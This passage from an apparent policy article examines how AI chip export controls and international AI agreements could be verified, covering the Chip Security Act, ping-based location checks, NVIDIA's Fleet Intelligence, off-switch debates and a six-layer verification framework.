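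Power readings are harder to dispute, and a large training run uses a lot of electricity for a long time, but so does a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify ordinary computing as AI training, and thinks regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on such monitoring.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely. If work began in January 2027, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, and that a new manufacturer outside the agreement could sell chips without the controls.

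For an agreement in the next few years, governments would have to rely mostly on inspections, existing records and devices they can add to today's accelerators. The same applies to export controls, as the main bill before the US Congress shows.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original bill required security mechanisms on exported AI chips and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

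The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Its examples include a periodic audit or inventory where the chips are supposed to be. The Commerce Department would choose among the options.

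The department would have to require a mechanism on covered chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect.

The legislation does not require companies to build a control permanently into a chip's circuits. Its definition allows hardware, but it would also allow an inspector to check chips against a list of serial numbers. The deadline makes new circuits even less likely because changing an accelerator's design takes a long time. The wording about feasibility on the day of enactment also steers the department towards existing methods.

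Software may be enough to achieve the bill's aims. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that location checks based on signal delay could run entirely in software and would be fairly cheap to introduce. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar describes a range of methods that governments could put in place in about a year. A software location check still relies on permanent parts of the chip, such as its boot code and the fuses that hold its key. The bill would use whatever parts manufacturers have already built in.

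Rehman, who says she has no legal background, thinks the word "periodic" is a serious weakness. Owners who know roughly when an inspector is coming can have the right chips in place, much as the smuggler with the Malaysian shell company did. Random or short-notice visits would make this harder. The department could presumably choose them, but the wording doesn't require it to.

The Chip Security Act now seems likely to pass as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in mid-November that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limiting chip exports to China. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding the bill and two other export bills to the defence act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell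 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders hadn't released the final text, so the bill's definition and deadlines could differ from the committee's version. If it becomes law this month with the same deadline, the first requirement would be due by December 2027.

Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict equipment for making advanced chips. Neither depends on a control inside an accelerator, but a sales ban gives smugglers more business, which makes it more important to know where the chips have gone.

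### Who supports it, and who objects

Supporters want to fix the problem CNAS described, that officials lose track of chips after export. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Support is bipartisan. Faisal reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backs all three bills and wants every exported chip to carry a tag showing its destination country.

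The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

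NVIDIA's recent actions make Foster's account more plausible. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out accelerators to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This shows that tracking is possible when customers want to comply, though the industry can still fairly call it "untested" on those who don't.

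NVIDIA has been much more hostile to off-switches than to location checks. In August 2025, its chief security officer wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. This is compatible with what Foster describes. An official can use a location check to learn something about a chip, while an off-switch lets somebody stop the chip, which makes it a target for attackers. Politicians and journalists often discuss the two together, so it's easy to mistake NVIDIA's cooperation on location checks for a concession on off-switches.

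China objects to both the restrictions and the idea of hidden controls. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. A year later, Beijing called the plan to add the three export bills to the defence act a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Any government would make some of these objections to a rival's export controls, but a buyer anywhere could reasonably ask what else a tracking tool might do after its next update.

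The bill's flexibility has a drawback, because the quickest location checks to add are the ones a manufacturer can change later. A small fixed circuit that could only answer location challenges would reassure the buyer more, but it would take years to reach the market.

### What a location check can tell officials

In a report, CSET assessed five ways to locate a chip: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. It judged each by whether officials could verify the result and whether the method was accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation, which times signals between the chip and trusted servers, met all four criteria.

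The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of inspections and pings. Inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, Feldgoise tells Tavenner. Inspections are still useful because a ping can't establish who moved a chip or why. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up its leads. Companies would choose their own methods at first, and the Commerce Department could make the best ones compulsory after a trial. CSET would also have a certified outside organisation run the servers, since a chip company has a conflict of interest when the suspect is its customer.

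The report is more cautious than many of the bill's supporters. It concludes that location checks would help at a feasible cost but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Location verification has limited precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles at best. It also says that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location, and that NVIDIA supports the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Older chips, including the H100, would need another method.

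A location check can tolerate some of these weaknesses because it doesn't have to stop anyone. If a smuggler disconnects a chip from the network, it stops responding, which is itself a lead. To avoid suspicion, the smuggler has to fake convincing responses for each missing chip. An off-switch offers no such fallback, because an owner who defeats it already has what they wanted.

Even a perfect location check would leave a large gap in export controls because it can't detect remote use. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The remotely used chips are in data centres outside China, where their exporters said they would be, so they would pass every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location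 of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a GPU in Singapore might be serving a US company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

To deal with remote use, cloud companies have to know who their customers are. Ansari rates identity checks as achievable in the near term but warns that a customer could spread its work over several providers. The providers would therefore have to share information as well as check identities, and neither measure needs a new circuit.

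The smuggling problem is large enough that an imperfect tool could still be worthwhile. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as Fleet Intelligence covers now. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from the cases that investigators caught. If location checks exposed even a few of the larger smuggling rings, they could noticeably strengthen export controls. But a few successes wouldn't be enough for an international agreement in which a single hidden cluster could be decisive.

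### Six ways to catch a violation

Baker and colleagues consider what states would need to be confident that a rival was following rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They propose six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The clearest view of what the chips are doing | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
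| Taps on the network between chips | Operators may be able to add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Sensors such as power meters | Operators may be able to add them to existing chips | They need a separate trusted cluster to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Cheats may employ a few loyal people |
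| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Some people can lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Only the first layer relies on the accelerator to report accurately on itself. The second includes flexHEG and devices that monitor the data from outside the accelerator, such as Cankaya and colleagues' gateway.

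The third layer works a little like an audit that compares a restaurant's declared sales with the food it bought. The operator declares which models it trained and which requests it answered. Trusted chips rerun samples of that work to check that the declaration is accurate, and the inspectors estimate how much computing the declared work should have taken. They compare this with an estimate of the data centre's total computing, based on its power use. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of the total, the operator has to explain the rest.

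To hide a training run, an operator would have to falsify the chips' logs in a way that was consistent with the network traffic and the electricity meter readings, and make sure that no staff revealed it. The on-chip meter can therefore be less secure than it would need to be if it were the only check.

Suppose the parties want a 95% chance of detecting a large violation. One mechanism alone would have to catch 95% of such violations. Three independent mechanisms would each need to catch only 63%, because the chance that all three miss is 0.37^3, or about 5%. Six would each need to catch only 39%.

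In practice, the layers aren't fully independent. The first three work only if inspectors know where the chips are, so a hidden data centre could defeat all three. Baker and colleagues rely on the other layers and on supplements such as satellite images to deal with this. An export-control system that tracked chips from the factory onwards would also help. This is one way a fairly weak location check could support a much more ambitious treaty.

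The technical layers also aren't ready. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but expect that states could get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff carefully.

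Lennart Heim, one of the paper's authors and a prominent advocate of governing AI through computing power, has separately argued for tempering enthusiasm about hardware-enabled mechanisms. Besides the security problems, the paper warns that verification could expose companies' secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. It urges particular caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

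Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a similar view of export controls, expecting people to get around any single point of control and arguing for governing in layers. Some layers can be quite crude. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports that in 2025 US authorities were hiding tracking devices in shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker in a shipment doesn't show what the chip does later, but it doesn't require cooperation from the chip's designer.

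Extra layers help much less with enforcement inside the chip. A whistleblower can reveal that a company has disabled its off-switches, and an intelligence agency might find the building, but the accelerators keep running until someone with authority over the site turns them off. Governments that can send inspectors to the site can accept a less tamper-resistant chip. If they are relying on the off-switch to make it safe to sell restricted accelerators to a country they can't inspect, the chip has to withstand attack almost entirely by itself.
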